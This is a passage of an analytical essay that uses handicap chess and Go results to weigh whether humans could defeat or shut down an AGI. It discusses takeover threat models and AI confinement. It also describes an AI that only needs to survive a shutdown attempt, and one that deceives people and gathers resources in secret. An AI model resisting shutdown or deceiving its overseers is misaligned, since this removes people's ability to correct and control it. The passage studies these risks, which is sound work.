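The value of extra resources also depends on who has them. In a comment that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player a little below grandmaster level, about 600 to the club players he taught and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because weaker players are more likely to lose the extra piece. To infer from titotal's games that humanity could use its resources to defeat an AGI, we would have to assume that people could coordinate well enough not to waste them.

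Some commenters thought we could learn nothing about AI from the experiment. Another replied that it would have been alarming if Stockfish had kept winning despite an overwhelming handicap, so its failure to do so had to be at least slightly reassuring. This reasoning is sound, but Leela's results have since come somewhat closer to the alarming outcome.

### Steering into a gap

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* uses the locked position with the useless rooks to warn about AI. A beginner can see that the position is a draw and Stockfish can't, but Stockfish still beats every human. By the same reasoning, the post predicts that an AI could take over the world if it were better than humans at everything except ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles.

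In Yudkowsky's (2025) short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a vain club player called Mr Humman refuses to believe that the International Master who has just beaten him is better at chess. A woman called Tessa tells him that other masters might find weaknesses in his opponent's play, but that he could not. She expects humans to be just as unable to find weaknesses in a superintelligence, which would not need to win every contest to take over the world anyway.

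The chess results support this as stated. Engines have misjudged fortresses for decades, yet over the same period they have gone from losing to world champions to being almost unbeatable, so an opponent's weakness does not protect someone who never gets a chance to exploit it.

An optimist can reply that a defender who can steer the game into the gap needs no other skill. Tang did this three times in one-minute games against Leela, and Restrepo drew 5 of 14 games at rook odds, mostly by blocking the position. In a simple model, the chance of surviving this way is

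P(survive) = P(reach the fortress) × P(hold it)

The second factor is close to one for a sound fortress, so survival depends almost entirely on the first.

GoteNoSente, a LessWrong commenter and strong club player, thought that positions which confuse Stockfish or Leela are easy to construct but very hard to exploit in a real game. He considered Go an exception but believed that programmers of Go engines had largely fixed the problem. Later tests by Tseng and colleagues show that they had not, since new attacks beat each new defence.

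He also suggests a general rule that favours the optimist. An AI's results at a task depend mostly on the parts it does best while it is far below human level, and on the parts it does worst once it is at or above human level. If he is right, the remaining gaps matter more as the AI improves.

Research on the structure of games suggests the opposite. A commenter on Yudkowsky's story cites DeepMind research that compares games to spinning tops. In the wide middle of the top, players of similar skill can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Near the point, where play is almost perfect, there are fewer such circles, so a weak player has less chance of beating a strong one with the right style. KataGo beats the best humans but loses to a program that a novice can beat, which doesn't fit this picture easily unless KataGo is still far from perfect play.

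People have found similar gaps outside games. Scientific American compares the attack on KataGo to "jailbreaks", prompts that make a chatbot give harmful information despite its training. In Go and chess, though, the people who exploited a gap had usually practiced a lot against the same opponent. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, and Kramnik prepared for months with a copy of Fritz.

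The optimist therefore has to assume that humans could find a weakness in the AI in advance and force the conflict into a situation where it mattered before anyone fixed it. Chess engines are a favourable case for this assumption because Stockfish's developers had little reason to fix its handling of fortresses. An AI whose plans depended on fixing a weakness would have a strong reason to do so.

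### When a draw leads to another round

A draw ends a chess game, and the stronger player has to accept the result. In a conflict over control of the world, a draw might only lead to another round. If humans survive each round with probability S, and the rounds are independent, they survive n rounds with probability Sⁿ.

If humans have Benjamin's 25% chance of surviving each round, their chance of surviving ten rounds is about one in a million. At 90% per round, it is about 35%. To have an even chance of surviving ten rounds, they would need about 93% per round, and for a hundred rounds they would need 99.3%.

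A human win might also end the conflict for good. Suppose each draw leads to another round until one side wins, as when shogi players replay a drawn game. If w is the human win rate and l the loss rate, the humans eventually win with probability

w / (w + l)

Draws drop out of this formula because they postpone the result without making a good one more likely. The table applies both calculations to matches from earlier sections.

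| Match | Survives one game | Survives ten in a row | Eventually wins if draws are replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level matches, 1997–2003 | 75% | 6% | 45% |
| Level matches, 2004–2006 | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Benjamin, draw odds, 2008 | 25% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| Benjamin, knight odds, 2025 | 88% | 26% | 67% |
| Jerusalem, rook odds, 2025 | 42% | 0.02% | 22% |

The figures are rough because the matches were short. For example, Benjamin's true chance of winning in 2008 was presumably a little above zero. But the figures show how much of the benefit of a draw comes from the rule that ends the game.

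Real rounds would probably not be independent. Suppose there is a 25% chance that humanity's defence is completely sound and a 75% chance that it fails at the first attempt. Humans then have a 25% chance of surviving one round, and the same chance of surviving ten or a thousand. A true fortress works like this. But the attacker may learn from each failure, as IBM's team did when it adjusted Deep Blue between games.

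The risk could also fall over time if humans used each reprieve to improve their defences. If it started at 10% and halved after every round, they would have about an 81% chance of surviving ten rounds, and further rounds would hardly reduce that chance. So we can infer long-run survival from surviving once only if the first draw ends the conflict or the risk falls quickly enough afterwards.

GoteNoSente compares keeping an AI confined to running a prison, where prisoners try to escape all the time but extremely rarely succeed. The example shows that a defence can hold for many rounds when the risk in each round is very low. But prisoners are not far more intelligent than their guards, so it doesn't show that the risk would stay low against an AGI.

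*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI would only have to be slightly but consistently better than humans to beat them, because small advantages build up. It estimates that in Dota 2, a team video game, every 1,500 extra rating points triple a player's odds of winning. A player rated 14,000 playing among players rated 2,000 would then have odds of 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

Small advantages become decisive in a long series. A side that wins 55% of rounds, with no draws, has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds and a 99.9% chance after 1,000. But being ahead matters only if the gains carry over. Chess players start each game with a full set of pieces, so a player who draws is no worse off in the next one. An AI that failed to take control might still gain money, computers or allies from the attempt.

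### Which side needs only a draw

In most of these arguments humans are trying to survive, but Hoel gives that role to the AI. He imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a single superintelligence has to defeat all of humanity. He compares it to StarCraft, a war strategy video game, with the AI starting with one worker and humans already holding bases all over the map. He argues that no strategy would consistently win from that position, however intelligent the player.

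A reader replied that staying alive is much easier than conquering the world, and that an AI would do better to find a safe niche. The reader meant this as reassurance, and it may be reassuring if a safe niche is all the AI wants. But if humans have to shut the AI down, the AI has draw odds, because it only has to survive while they have to win.

Games at material odds show how much that could help a skilled side with fewer resources.

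| Games | Human wins | Human avoids defeat | Engine avoids defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| titotal–Stockfish, queen odds | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Benjamin–Leela, knight odds, 2025 | 25% | 88% | 75% |
| Jerusalem, rook odds | 16% | 42% | 84% |
| Top bullet players–Leela, queen odds | 13% | 24% | 87% |

In Jerusalem, the humans had an extra rook and plenty of time, yet they won only 5 of 31 games against Leela. An advantage that gives humans a fair chance of surviving may therefore be far too small to remove an AI that only needs to survive. Hoel's argument is about whether the AI could conquer the world, not whether humans could get rid of it.

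The last two columns add up to more than 100% wherever there were draws, because both sides survive a draw. If neither side wants more than survival, both can get what they need.

The weaker side's chance of a draw depends on the stronger side's aims as well as its skill. A commenter on Yudkowsky's story illustrates this with two imaginary chess programs that never make a theoretical mistake. One always chooses the moves that humans find hardest to answer, and the other offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn. If chess is a draw, nobody can beat either program, but the first would beat every human while the second would draw with all of them.

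A human who hopes to draw against an AGI has to assume either that the AGI would accept a draw or that it could not prevent one. Chess engines offer little evidence for the first assumption, because they accept or refuse draws according to settings that programmers choose.

The balance of resources may also change before any conflict starts. Another of Hoel's readers expected people to voluntarily let AI make their decisions, because it made better ones, until they could no longer manage without it. Humans would then be the side with no way to win. Handicap chess has no equivalent, since players don't come to rely on the engine's advice and give back their extra material.

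### Rules, hidden moves and time

A chess player can see the whole board, and the opponent has to wait for each move. titotal acknowledges that real conflicts are different and that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. His critics think these differences are large enough to make the analogy useless.

One of them argues that an AI with few resources would not start an open fight. It would cooperate, make alliances, deceive people and gather resources in secret until it was strong enough. A handicap game leaves out this stage, because both players know from the first move that they are opponents.

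Yudkowsky's story ends with that kind of surprise. While Humman is explaining why machines will always need people like him, flying robots the size of mosquitoes land on his neck and Tessa's and kill them both. The story is fiction and not evidence that such an attack is possible, but it does show that a survival strategy from chess assumes the defender can see every threat. Tang and Restrepo relied on this to hold their positions.

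*more thoughts on the human agi war* also predicts that an AGI would make slow, hidden moves that never cause general alarm, but adds that humans can make several moves before an AGI exists to respond. This head start would be most useful for building defences that don't depend on noticing an attack in time.

Speed is another problem. A commenter on titotal's post points out that a fast AI gains little in chess because it has to wait for its opponent, whereas in the real world it might make a thousand moves for every human one. Benjamin did much better at knight odds in slower games, which suggests that this difference could matter a lot. An opponent that never had to wait would presumably take away much of what a defender gains from extra time.

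The draws in chess also depend on rules that the attacker can't break. Leela could not ignore the fifty-move rule in its games with Tang, and the bishops in Penrose's position can never reach a light square. The critic who expects a weak AI to avoid an open fight notes that a losing player could turn the board over, but that this would probably count as a defeat unless the player could overpower the opponent or the judges. In a conflict without judges, an AI might be able to break the rules and overpower its opponent.

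Mathematics may set some limits that an AI couldn't overcome. GoteNoSente suggests that even a superintelligence with an enormous computer might find only modest improvements on today's best attacks against AES-128, a standard method of encryption. If so, encrypted data would be like a chess fortress. However, nobody has proved that AES is secure, which weakens the comparison with Penrose's bishops, where the argument is a proof. GoteNoSente also accepts that an intelligent attacker can sometimes get around a mathematical guarantee, for instance by stealing the key.

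Flexible rules can also help the defender. A chess player can't change the rules to save a collapsing fortress, but a government might be able to change them to save its currency. Two commenters on titotal's post discussed Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's plan to forge British banknotes. One thought it had come close to destroying the money system, which showed how fragile human institutions are. The other replied that a government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth, then issued more secure notes.

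Humans may also have AI on their own side. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that people could control might help them defeat a much more intelligent one. Correspondence chess offers some support for a more modest version, in which the weaker AI only has to help them survive, because players who use engines to catch their mistakes rarely lose. But their opponents use engines too, and the engines have no preference about who wins. To apply this result to AI, we would have to assume that the helper could catch our worst mistakes and was really working for us.
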